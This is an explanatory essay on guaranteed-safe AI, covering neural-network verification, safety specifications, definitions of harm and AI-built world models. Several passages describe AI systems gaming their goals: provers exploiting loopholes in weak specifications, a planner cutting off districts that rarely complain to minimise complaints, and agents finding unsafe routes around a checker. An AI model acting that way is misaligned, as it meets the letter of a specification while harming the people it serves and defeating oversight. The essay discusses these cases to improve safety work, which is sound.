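A person can guess a good *V* for a water tank in a few minutes. For a drone flown by a neural network, nobody knows what shape the function should have, so researchers train a second neural network to be the certificate. *Formal synthesis of Lyapunov neural networks* (Abate et al., 2021) does this for Lyapunov functions, using a loop between a learner and a solver.

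1. The learner trains the network until the inequality holds at a set of sample states.
2. The solver searches the whole region, including the states between the samples, for one where the inequality fails.
3. If the solver finds such a state, the learner adds it to the samples and trains again. If the solver shows that there isn't one, the certificate is valid.

The refilling tank shows why the second step matters. A learner seeking a high probability might propose a *V* that grows fivefold with each 5 m³ lost. That would give a guarantee of 99.2%, above the true probability. The solver rejects this *V* because its expected value after an hour is 0.8 × ⅕ + 0.2 × 5 = 1.16 times its present value. The learner then tries a factor of 3, which passes.

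Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis for the ARIA programme she now directs, presents learned certificates as a way around proofs that may be intractable, such as a proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. An AI system does the hard work of finding a certificate, and a small, trusted checker verifies it. She expects checking to take far less work than finding. This division works well for proofs about code, where a kernel does the checking, but checking a neural certificate is a much bigger job.

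### Bounding what a neural network can output

To check a neural certificate, a solver has to prove that an inequality about a network holds for every input in a region. Engineers usually first merge the controller, the certificate and the equations of motion into one large network whose output shows whether the inequality holds. They then need a bound on that output.

A toy network has one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The first neuron receives *x*, the second receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs. The task is to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

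The crudest method tracks a range for each neuron. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds the sum between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to be conclusive because the method ignores that the two neurons are never active together. There are two ways to fix this.

- **Split the problem.** If *x* is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If *x* is positive, the second outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1. Researchers call this branch and bound.
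- **Keep track of *x*.** The first neuron's output never exceeds (1 + *x*)/2 and the second's never exceeds (1 − *x*)/2. The *x* cancels when they are added, and the sum is at most 1 without any splitting.

The best tools do both, using graphics processors. Splitting takes the most computation, because twenty neurons that could each be on or off allow more than a million combinations, though a good tool rules out most of them in large groups.

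### What the 2026 competition could verify

Researchers have compared these tools every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest round, in which 13 tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost. For each problem, a tool had a limited time to prove a property of a network or find an input that breaks it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

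| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Range of inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | the whole state space | 12 of 12 |
| Lyapunov functions for a drone in a vertical plane | 275 | 6 | bands of the state space | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting power flows in a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | small changes to a known load | 68 of 69 |
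| Generating images of a road | 500,000–68 million | 5 | small ranges | 20 of 21 |
| Classifying photographs into 100 types | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | small changes to one photograph | 160 of 200 |

When researchers first posed the collision-avoidance problems, some took days to solve and runs on others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them within a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

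The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A network with millions of parameters is manageable if it has only five inputs, and one with 402 inputs is manageable if each input can change only slightly. Certificates are harder to prove because the inequality has to hold across the whole state space. The certificates in the competition have at most six dimensions, yet only two of the 13 tools proved any of the drone's Lyapunov properties.

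The grid problems concern a neural network that predicts a solution for a given load, so solving them doesn't show that a controller keeps the grid stable over time. They still look closest to the power grid example that advocates of guaranteed-safe AI often mention. Other problem sets cover very small disturbances. In one, the task is to certify a robot's vision against camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

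The competition's largest network is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The leading developers don't publish the sizes of their current models, but OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than 1,200 times as many. Transformers, which underlie language models, are also harder to bound. The two in the competition's vision set have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because their designers kept them shallow and narrow.

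*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)* computes bounds on the next word that GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, will predict when its input shifts slightly. At a shift of 0.002, the method certified 40% of cases. The bounds depend on a safety multiplier tuned by testing, so they are not proven, though the fact that no certified case failed in 450 checks is strong evidence for them. Even a proof would establish only that the next word stays the same, which has little to do with whether the model is safe.

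The gap in scale rules out only plans to verify the frontier model itself, because a gatekeeper and its backup controller can both be small. Ammann describes certified systems of this kind, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

### Why checking may stay expensive

A simple way to check that an inequality holds everywhere is to divide the state space into small cells and bound the expression over each one. With 100 slices per dimension, a two-dimensional system has 10,000 cells and a six-dimensional one has a trillion. A drone flying freely in three dimensions has twelve state variables, which makes 10²⁴ cells. At a billion cells a second, the six-dimensional check takes about 17 minutes and the twelve-dimensional one over 30 million years.

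Real tools do much better by cutting finely only where a bound is too loose, but no method is likely to avoid the problem in general. One set in the competition consists of small ReLU networks translated from a type of logic puzzle that computer scientists believe is hard in the worst case. A method that could verify every such network quickly could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

Ammann expects checking a certificate to take far less work than finding one, which seems right for some certificates and doubtful for others. The tank's Lyapunov inequality follows from the fact that a square is never negative. That argument covers every level and demand at once, without dividing them into cells, and a proof assistant can check it in an instant. A language model that is good at Lean should also be good at proposing such formulas and proving the inequalities. A trained network rarely allows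 such a short proof, because most of the proof is a long list of cases that mathematical skill doesn't shorten much.

AI can help to write better checkers, though. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, whose underlying methods go back to 2018. Stony Brook's older tool came eleventh. Bak is an expert in the field and most of the techniques in Vibecheck already existed, so the result mainly shows how fast AI can assemble and tune known methods. Vibecheck did little to extend what checkers can solve. On the photographs, it solved 158 problems to α,β-CROWN's 160.

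The answers also deserve less trust than a kernel's. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. Competitors that claim a property can be violated have to supply an input that violates it, but those that claim it always holds don't yet have to supply a proof, so a flaw that every tool misses goes unnoticed. SobolBox, which only samples inputs and declares a property true if it finds no violation, got full marks on one set of problems. Many tools also assume that networks compute with exact numbers, while real hardware rounds.

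Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal, but a guaranteed-safe system would need them from the start. Such proofs would also make it possible to train AI to do this work, as Lean's kernel has for Lean proofs.

### Joining certified parts

Splitting a system into parts could greatly reduce the number of cells to check. Ten parts with three dimensions each need 10 million cells in total if engineers can check them separately, compared with 10⁶⁰ if they check them as a single system with thirty dimensions.

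Checking parts separately requires a contract for each one, with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. If each part's assumption follows from the guarantees of the parts that feed it, the whole system is safe.

It fixes the problem with the town's two pumps, whose gatekeepers each approved 15 m³ at a level of 35 m³ and together overshot. The pumps must together bring the current level, *x*, to between 40 and 60 m³. Each gatekeeper can guarantee that its own pump adds between half of 40 − *x* and half of 60 − *x*, and assume the same of the other. At 35 m³, each pump may add between 2.5 and 12.5 m³, so both gatekeepers reject the requests for 15 without needing to know how much the other pump is actually adding.

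For continuous systems, Capucci and Myers work out how Lyapunov functions combine. Suppose a second tank follows the same pump rule with steady demand, but its inflow changes by 0.2 m³ an hour for each cubic metre by which the first tank is off target. The two certificates satisfy

- rate of change of *V*₁ ≤ −½*V*₁ + 2*a*²
- rate of change of *V*₂ ≤ −½*V*₂ + 0.08*V*₁

Adding them gives a certificate for the pair, *V*₁ + *V*₂, which falls at a rate of 0.42*V*₁ + ½*V*₂, apart from the effect of the town's demand. The second tank's disturbance uses up 0.08 of the first tank's ½. Capucci and Myers call this 0.08 the slack. The method works as long as some of the original decrease is left.

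Sometimes there is none left because the combined system is unstable. Suppose the town wants its tanks to rise and fall together, so each controller pumps in an extra 0.6 m³ an hour for every cubic metre by which the other tank is above target. Each tank is stable on its own, but when both are 1 m³ too high, each loses 0.5 m³ an hour through its own rule and gains 0.6 m³ an hour because of the other, so both keep rising.

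Similar rules exist for other certificates. In *Compositional policy learning in stochastic control systems with formal guarantees* (2023), Žikelić and colleagues split a task into stages and trained a controller and a supermartingale for each. If three stages each succeed with probability at least 96.3%, and each ends where the next may begin, the whole task succeeds with probability at least 89%. *Safety of layered control systems via control barrier morphisms* (2026) proves that separate certificates for the same system, such as a barrier function and a Lyapunov function, combine into a single certificate.

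Capucci and Myers deal only with the abstract algebra and leave practical tools to future work. Someone also has to decide where to divide a system and what each part may assume. Language models could help with this, because a bad contract fails a check and does little harm. Some systems are hard to divide. When one line in a power grid fails, for example, the flows on many others change almost at once.

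## Writing the safety specification

In every proof so far, somebody had already written down the statement to be proved. The tank's engineers turned the wish that the tank never run dry into a specification: the tank must never hold less than 10 m³ at the hourly reading. That involved translating the wish into mathematical terms without changing its meaning, and deciding what people should accept, such as how large a reserve the town needs and how often it could put up with a shortage.

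The engineers' translation is mistaken because it covers only the readings, while the wish covered every moment. Suppose the gatekeeper uses the wider range from 10 to 55 m³. The tank is at 10 m³, and the gatekeeper approves pumping at the full 20 m³ an hour. The next reading will be at least 15 m³, so the specification holds. But if the town draws its 15 m³ in the first ten minutes, the pump will have added only 3.3 m³ by then, and the tank will be empty.

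AI has become good at translating requirements into formal specifications, at least for small programs, and at finding mistakes in those specifications. It helps much less with deciding what a specification should require, because that depends on what people want.

### Scoring code, specification and proof separately

Two benchmarks from 2025 come closest to measuring directly how unevenly AI has improved, because they score specifications separately from programs and proofs.

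*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 189 small programming tasks in Lean. For each task, a model reads an English description and has to write a program, a specification and a proof. The specification consists of a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the input. One task is to remove the element at position *k* from a list. Positions start at 0, so the correct precondition is that *k* is less than the length of the list. A model that writes "*k* is less than the length minus one" wrongly excludes the last element. A test that removes the last of five elements exposes this mistake.

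OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model at the time, wrote a correct program for 72.6% of the tasks, a correct specification for 52.3% and an accepted proof for only 4.9%. EasyProver has since resolved every task.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee et al., 2025) sets a stricter test for specifications. It has 161 tasks adapted from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, each with a reference specification written by hand. The model writes its own specification without seeing the reference, then has to prove that the two are equivalent, meaning that any program that meets one also meets the other. For the task of adding two numbers, *x* and *y*, the reference requires that the result minus *x* minus *y* equals zero. A model wrote that the result equals *x* + *y* and proved the two equivalent. This addition task was the only one any model completed from end to end in 2025.

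*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, May 2026) tested three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on the same tasks. It also found that about half of the reference specifications were arguably wrong, so the last column of the table covers only tasks with a sound reference.

| Task | Best in 2025 | Best in 2026 | Best in 2026, sound references only |
|---|---|---|---|
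| Specification proved equivalent to the reference | 3 of 161 (2%) | 67 of 161 (42%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Program proved to meet the reference | 14 of 161 (9%) | 105 of 161 (65%) | 72 of 78 (92%) |
| Both | 1 of 161 (1%) | 59 of 161 (37%) | 59 of 78 (76%) |

The 2026 agents had better tools and at least an hour per attempt, compared with ten minutes in 2025, so better models account for only part of the gain. The results still fit the claim that AI has sped up proof more than specification. Proof was the weakest skill in *VERINA* in 2025, but by 2026 agents were better at proving programs correct than at matching a specification.

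In its first run, Claude failed to prove its specification equivalent to the reference on 102 of the 161 tasks, only 4 of them because it ran out of time. It attributed 66 failures to faults in the reference, 9 to faults in its own specification, and one to both. In the other 22, it judged that the two specifications were different but reasonable readings of the same English.

### People make these mistakes too

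Thakur and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 minutes reviewing each other's, more than 100 hours in total. Yet Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 specifications, and Thakur and colleagues accepted every finding.

In 48 of the 80, the annotator understood the task but made a mistake writing it in Lean. The most common mistake was writing "and" where the meaning was "if". For the tank, "if the level is below 40, the pump runs" would become "the level is below 40 and the pump runs". No controller can satisfy that when the tank holds 50 m³, so a correct pump rule would fail. Twelve other specifications were wrong because Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently from how the annotator intended. In another 21, the annotator misread the English description.

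Claude made far fewer mistakes. By its own assessment, 10 of its 161 specifications were wrong in the first run and 2 in the second, after it received general guidelines and the test cases. Self-assessment is weak evidence, but Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work and found its classifications reliable. The tasks are short, familiar exercises that may have appeared in the models' training data. Still, for functions of this size, AI probably now translates English into Lean more accurately than the people who built the benchmark.

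Some of the descriptions were harder to translate than they looked. One task asks for the *n*th Fibonacci number that is also prime. Whether there are infinitely many such numbers is an open problem in mathematics, so nobody can yet prove that a program will always find the next one. People noticed this only when they wrote the task down formally.

### Well-formed and wrong

AI does much worse on translations further from textbook programming. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety for AI agents, which carry out tasks by choosing a series of actions. They call specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated English into PDDL, a formal language that describes what each action requires and changes. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning, though models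 generally produce valid PDDL.

Translations like these are dangerous because software accepts them. Suppose the town's rule is "don't open the drain valve until the operator has confirmed". A model might translate this as "the operator confirms, and the drain valve opens", which leaves out the order. The formula is valid, so a verifier can check plans against it, and it will pass a plan that opens the valve first and gets confirmation afterwards. A syntax error would have stopped the engineers at once, but this mistake gives them false confidence.

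The survey's numbers are uncertain. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, since each rests on one or two studies in a narrow area. A single reviewer did the original screening, and when three of the researchers repeated the search in September 2026, they found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed. The gap between 34% on planning problems and the agents' results on *CLEVER* may partly reflect different models and tools. But the survey shows where researchers have put their effort: 15 of the 38 studies are mainly about verification and 8 about specification.

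### Specifications that are too easy to meet

A specification can be too strict and reject correct programs, or too weak and accept wrong ones. Engineers soon notice when a specification is too strict, because it rejects programs that should pass. They usually don't notice that one is too weak until a program it accepted fails.

If the engineers require only that every action the gatekeeper approves keeps the tank between 25 and 55 m³, a gatekeeper that approves nothing meets the specification. The old pump rule then always runs the tank, and the AI system the town paid for never controls it.

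If an engineer swaps the two limits on demand, the theorem covers only hours in which demand is at least 15 m³ and at most 5 m³. No such hours exist, so the theorem is true of any pump rule, including one that never turns the pump on, and Lean accepts a one-line proof.

Both kinds of emptiness turn up in published work. Thakur and colleagues describe a task from an earlier benchmark, whose specifications a language model had written. The program must find the lowest cost of winning over every voter in an election. The specification requires only that this cost is not negative, is no more than the cost of paying everyone, and is zero in a few simple cases. A program that always returns 0 meets all of these requirements. *CLEVER* also has an empty case, because it counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can meet either. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

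A formal statement can match a written problem and still miss what its author meant, as mathematicians have found with Paul Erdős's open problems. In late 2025 Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, which produced a Lean proof within hours. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them. Terence Tao pointed out that without that condition, the problem follows from a known result. The Lean statement faithfully translated the published wording, so finding the omission required knowing what Erdős had meant, not just comparing the two texts. Problem 728 was worded so loosely that people had to work out which version Erdős probably intended before an AI proof in early 2026 could count as a solution.

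Better provers make weak specifications more dangerous. An AI system that searches thousands of possible proofs will find an easy one, and if the specification has a loophole, the easy proof often relies on it. A human prover might have questioned why the problem was so simple.

Adding rules about single actions doesn't fix a specification that leaves out the system's purpose. Dantas and colleagues report a study in which a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions by AI agents handling transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has yet replicated the study.

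### Testing a specification

A kernel can check a proof, but no program can check whether a specification matches what people meant. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can judge this. Engineers can still do a lot to find mistakes before they ask the user.

Lahiri describes a way to test a specification before anyone has written the program. Engineers collect example inputs with correct outputs, and the specification should accept all of them. They then change each output to something wrong, and the specification should reject the altered examples.

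The gatekeeper's specification fails this test because it puts no conditions on refusals. At 30 m³, the gatekeeper should approve a proposal to pump 12 m³, and at 38 m³, it should refuse a proposal to leave the pump off. The specification accepts both of these responses. It also correctly rejects approving the second proposal, which could take the tank down to 23 m³, but it wrongly accepts refusing the first. The engineers can repair it by requiring the gatekeeper to approve an action if *and only if* the action keeps the tank in range.

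Lahiri gives a real example of this fault. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists but didn't require every shared element to be in the result, so an empty list always passed. Automated tests caught this, along with several other errors that the reviewers missed.

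**Counterexamples.** Software can also generate random inputs and look for one on which a specification behaves strangely. This is useful and takes very little compute, but when other researchers tried it on *CLEVER*, they flagged only 18 of the 161 specifications. The AI agents found 80 by reasoning about what each task meant. For the swapped limits on demand, the best check is to ask for one example that meets the theorem's assumptions. If no such example exists, the theorem is trivially true.

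A prover sometimes gets stuck because the specification is missing a condition. For example, the prover could not prove the theorem about the day's pumping total because the total didn't fit in one byte. AI makes this check much faster, since it can attempt a proof within minutes of someone writing the specification.

But failed proofs find only some kinds of mistake. *CLEVER* has 81 tasks with a flawed reference specification, counting one with a faulty supporting definition. Claude found the flaw in 44 of them while trying to prove programs correct. In another 34, it wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed specification. This happened in 13 of the 17 cases where the flaw made the specification weaker, for example by leaving out a constraint, and in 21 of the other 64. The sample is small and Sosso and colleagues call the comparison exploratory, but the difference makes sense because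 a weaker statement is easier to prove. In a safety specification, being too weak is the dangerous kind of mistake, because a system could meet the specification and still be unsafe.

**Second drafts.** The most effective check in the *CLEVER* audit was to write the specification again independently and try to prove the two versions equivalent. If they differ, at least one is wrong or the original request was ambiguous. Together, GPT-5.4 and Kimi found problems in 77 of the 81 flawed references. Their verdicts were not used to compile that list. They also raised 8 objections to sound references, 5 of them on tasks with more than one reasonable reading.

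Drafts can share a mistake. On a few of the flawed tasks, an agent's specification was equivalent to the reference because both contained the same error. If every draft of the tank's specification leaves out flooding, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

### Asking people about the right cases

Two drafts can differ without either being wrong. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the answer could be [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of the 2, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that appears more than once. Mathematical skill can't determine which one the user wanted.

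In *CLEVER*, no agent-written specification matched 13 of the sound reference specifications, because the agents had read the descriptions differently. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write out all the reasonable readings of the description for each task where it had not yet matched the reference. It produced 290 candidates for 105 tasks, and only 15 of them, covering 11 tasks, were equivalent to the reference. The readings differed most often over unusual inputs, such as what a program should do with an empty list.

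Asking users about specific examples is better. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, has a language model write several versions of a program and then looks for an input on which they give different answers. It shows the user that input with one of the answers and asks whether the answer is right. A user who wants the elements shared by two lists might see the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 with the answer 2, 2. If she says no, TiCoder discards every version that keeps duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged correctly whether AI-written code did what it should 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. Each question took little effort to answer, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems.

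The same method would have caught the engineers' first mistake. One draft of "the tank must never run dry" covers only the hourly readings, and another covers every moment. They differ because a tank at 10 m³ can run dry between readings if the town draws its water early in the hour. An AI system could find that case and ask whether it matters, and an engineer could answer at once, even one who had never thought about the minutes between readings.

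*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that progress in AI could also speed up specification writing, because AI systems can suggest specifications, criticise them and generate cases on which two candidates differ. The evidence since 2024 supports this for small programs. AI now drafts specifications, writes tests, searches for counterexamples and compares drafts, all of which used to take expert time. A person still has to answer the questions this work raises, and the number of questions will grow with the size of the system.

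Engineers can reduce the number of specifications that people must read. Lahiri points out that a single well-chosen invariant for a software module can replace hundreds of specifications for its individual functions. Engineers can also specify a whole system instead of its parts. For example, they can state that a car must not hit anything, although nobody can state mathematically what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. At Level 5 of the specification ladder in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, AI writes the parts of a specification and people audit every one.

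### What counts as harm

Many requirements for AI systems use words that have no agreed mathematical meaning. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of requiring that an AI system never take an action that might plausibly cause a person to be harmed. To turn that into a specification, somebody has to define both harm and causation.

The obvious definition of harm, that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it, fails in two kinds of case. Suppose the AI system that runs a town's water closes the valve to a hospital, and a careless worker would otherwise have closed it a minute later. The hospital would have lost its water either way, so by this definition the AI did no harm. Now suppose the AI could have filled a family's swimming pool for free but didn't. The family would have been better off if it had, so the definition counts this as harm.

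Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) that deals with both. (Halpern is also a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.) It needs a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. It also needs a number for how good each outcome is for the person, and a default, which is the level that the person could normally expect. Roughly, an action harms a person if

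- the outcome is worse for the person than the default, and
- the AI could have acted differently, and acting as it did *rather than* in that other way caused this outcome *rather than* a better one.

They use Halpern's earlier definition of causation, which lets us hold some variables at the values they actually took while changing the action. In the hospital's case, the worker did not close the valve. If we hold that fixed and suppose that the AI had left the valve open, the hospital would have had water. So the AI caused the shortage, and since the hospital is below its default, the AI harmed it. The family without a full pool still has its default, a normal water supply, so nobody harmed it.

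The definition gives conflicting answers when people disagree about the default. Suppose that during a drought the AI cuts each household from 150 litres of water a day to 100, although it could have bought more from a neighbouring town. If the default is the usual 150 litres, the AI has harmed every household. If the default is an emergency ration of 80 litres, it has harmed none of them. Whether the AI has done harm therefore depends on the default, which the definition does not determine.

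A ban on harm can also be impossible to obey. During the warehouse fire, the AI can send water to the hydrants and leave some homes dry, or keep the homes supplied and let the warehouse burn. Each choice leaves somebody below their default whom the other would have spared. No action therefore meets a specification that the AI must never harm anyone, just as no controller could keep the level below 40 m³ in a tank that already contains 50 m³.

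The specification then has to weigh harms against each other. In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern show that the natural method of adding up everyone's expected harm can give answers most people would reject. For example, cutting off water to 10,000 people for ten minutes adds up to 100,000 minutes without water, while cutting it off to one dialysis patient for a day adds up to 1,440. A system that minimises the total would cut off the patient. The paper discusses alternatives from decision theory, but choosing among them is an ethical decision.

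### Proxies

Engineers often avoid defining a difficult concept by measuring something that usually goes with it. The town might measure hardship by the number of complaints. This works as long as nobody is trying to reduce that number. An AI system that plans the water supply to minimise complaints may learn to cut off the districts where people rarely complain. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

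The better an AI system is at planning, the more accurate its specification has to be, because the system will find more of the cases where meeting the specification doesn't achieve the real aim. So although progress in AI makes specifications easier to write, it also requires them to be more accurate.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a partial remedy by requiring that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. Once the tank is certain to stay above 10 m³, the AI gains nothing by pushing the level higher, whereas a system told to make complaints as rare as possible always has a reason to push further. A system may still reach a set limit in a way that nobody intended.

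Another approach is to learn the specification from data about what people choose or approve of. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lists several problems with this. Different preferences can produce the same behaviour, so even unlimited data may not reveal which preferences people have. For example, a household may use little water because it is careful, poor or away. The results also depend heavily on assumptions about how people's choices reflect their preferences, and the learned model is usually a neural network that nobody can interpret. A proof that a controller satisfies such a network is useful only to the extent that the network captures what people want.

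### Who sets the acceptable risk

Even a perfect definition of harm leaves open how much risk to accept. By definition, guaranteed-safe AI needs a specification that encodes society's criteria for risk, which people should ideally settle by deliberating together. These criteria can take the form of a societal risk curve, which sets a maximum frequency for events of each size. The town might accept ten minutes without water once a year, but a whole day without it only once a century.

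AI can show people how each choice affects the size of the tank. Covering a one-hour fire raised it from 55 to 70 m³. Covering a two-hour fire followed by at least ten ordinary hours would raise it to 95 m³, with the pump switching on below 80 m³. An AI system could extend this list to other kinds of fire and prove every entry in minutes. The people who pay for the tank and live near the warehouse should decide whether protection against a two-hour fire is worth another 25 m³.

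AI may be able to help people reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., Science, 2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in small groups that discussed divisive questions such as Brexit and immigration.

1. Each person privately wrote down an opinion.
2. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's common view.
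3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picked the winner.
4. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Outside judges also rated the AI's statements higher for clarity and fairness, and groups were less divided after the process than before.

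This is good evidence that AI can find wording that a group will support, cheaply enough to involve thousands of people. It is weaker evidence that AI can help a town set a risk limit, because the participants discussed general political questions and didn't have to live with the result. They also preferred the AI to the human mediators by only a modest margin, 56% to 44%.

AI developers have asked the public how their systems should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them, and then trained a model on the outcome. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Respondents mostly agreed with it. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed the document on some points and left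 it alone on others. In both cases, a company decided which questions to ask and what to do with the answers.

All of these exercises produced sentences in ordinary language, which somebody would still have to translate into formal language before a verifier could use them. For example, a town meeting might agree unanimously that nobody should go without water during a fire, but disagree about whether that includes water for a garden hose. An AI system could find a case that two formal drafts of the sentence treat differently and ask the meeting to decide it, as TiCoder does with a single developer.

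## Modelling physical systems

A specification can refer only to quantities in the world model. A rule about water for garden hoses needs a model that separates the hoses from the hydrants, and even the limit of 10 m³ needs an account of what fills and empties the tank. To build the model, somebody has to

1. choose which quantities to include,
2. write equations for how they change,
3. fit the numbers in those equations to data,
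4. test the model in conditions that the data didn't cover, and
5. state where the model applies.

AI now does much of the writing and fitting of models for systems with a few variables. Few experiments measure how well it chooses those variables. Testing a model beyond the data it was fitted to and stating its limits require evidence from the system itself, which often nobody has collected.

### Choosing the variables

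The tank ran dry because the engineers had not accounted for fires. A language model might well have included them, because language models are trained on far more accident reports than any water engineer has read. They should be good at listing what could drain a town's tank, such as fires, burst mains or a valve left open.

Experiments rarely test this, though. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), a paper on AI systems that plan their own experiments, points out that in NewtonBench, a benchmark for discovering physical laws, the AI is given the relevant variables in advance. The paper's own chemistry tasks are a little harder, because the AI can set seven quantities, including temperature and acidity, and must find out which ones affect the reaction. But the AI still receives a list of all seven, whereas the engineers' list did not include fires.

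A modeller also has to choose a level of detail. A circuit diagram doesn't show that the pump's power supply can fail. A model of every atom in the power station would include all the ways the supply can fail, but no computer could run it. Engineers usually start with the circuit diagram and add a few failures by hand, so the model includes a power cut only if someone thought to add it.

Under the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the world model should cover every possible effect that matters to the specification, and overstate those effects where feasible. No program can check that the model includes all of them. People notice an unnecessary variable because it slows verification, but they may not notice a missing one until the omitted effect occurs.

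### Writing the equations and fitting them

Language models can write a world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that includes random choices. Each hour, a program for the town might draw the ordinary demand from a range that depends on the time of day, and start a fire with a probability of 1 in 20,000. While a fire burns, the program would add 30 m³ to each hour's demand. It would then subtract the total demand from the water in the tank. Fitting the program to the waterworks' records sets the numbers, and running it many times shows how often the tank empties.

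*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that this method could scale, because AI systems do most of the work, and that people may find the resulting models easy to read. For example, a fire chief who knows no mathematics could object to the line about how long a fire lasts. According to the paper, accurate prediction will probably be the main difficulty.

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, describes a system that does the writing, the fitting and part of the testing.

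1. A language model proposes several sets of equations.
2. Ordinary numerical code fits each set to the data and gives it a weight, which is higher if it fits well with few adjustable numbers.
3. The code picks the next experiment by looking for one on which the leading candidates disagree.
4. If even the best candidate predicts badly, the language model proposes more.

The language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, has no other role. Murphy mostly ran the fitting on a laptop.

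In one set of tests, Murphy's system had to find the formula for the speed of a simulated chemical reaction, starting from three measurements and choosing 22 more. In one test, the true formula involved an inhibitor and the temperature. After 15 measurements, Murphy's system had found the formula multiplied by three unnecessary factors, and its predictions were good enough to pass. The system from *LLM-AutoSciLab*, which combines a language model with an evolutionary search for formulas, raised the temperature to the power of 25.8 and failed badly. On another reaction, Murphy's system chose the wrong kind of curve and failed, while the evolutionary search passed.

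A second set of tests used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that American regulators have accepted in place of some animal trials. The simulator tracks 13 hidden quantities for each virtual patient, but the AI system receives only noisy readings of glucose and insulin. The system started with two combinations of meals and insulin doses and could try four more before predicting the response to twelve new ones. For one patient, it added to its model a hidden quantity for insulin that lingers in the body and another for the delay in the sensor. Its predictions were better than those the same language model made directly from the same data.

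These are impressive results for a few dollars' worth of experiments on simulators. But a simulator is itself a set of equations, so a fairly short, correct model of it exists. Such a model may not exist for a real pumping station.

### Rediscovering altered laws

Language models know the textbook laws of physics, so a fair test of discovery needs laws they can't have read about. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) contains 108 new laws, made by altering each of 12 known ones, for example by changing an exponent. An AI agent chooses inputs, such as two masses and the distance between them, and receives the result, repeating this until it submits a formula. The formula counts as correct only if it has the same mathematical form as the hidden law, whatever the constants. In the harder versions, the hidden law is one part of a larger system, and the agent knows the other parts.

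*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) reported results for small, newer models, including a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's Muse Glimmer. The set-ups may differ in detail, so comparisons across the table are rough.

| Model | All tasks | Easiest (slightly altered law on its own) | Hardest (heavily altered law in a complex system) |
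|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.3% | 20.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | 98.6% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5 | 72.9% | 92.4% | 29.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 66.5% | 94.4% | 12.5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B with a record of its hypotheses | 72.1% | 94.4% | 16.7% |

A small 2026 model could therefore do about as well overall as a leading 2025 model, but it still failed five times out of six on the hardest tasks. Larger 2026 models probably do better, but Yu and colleagues didn't test them.

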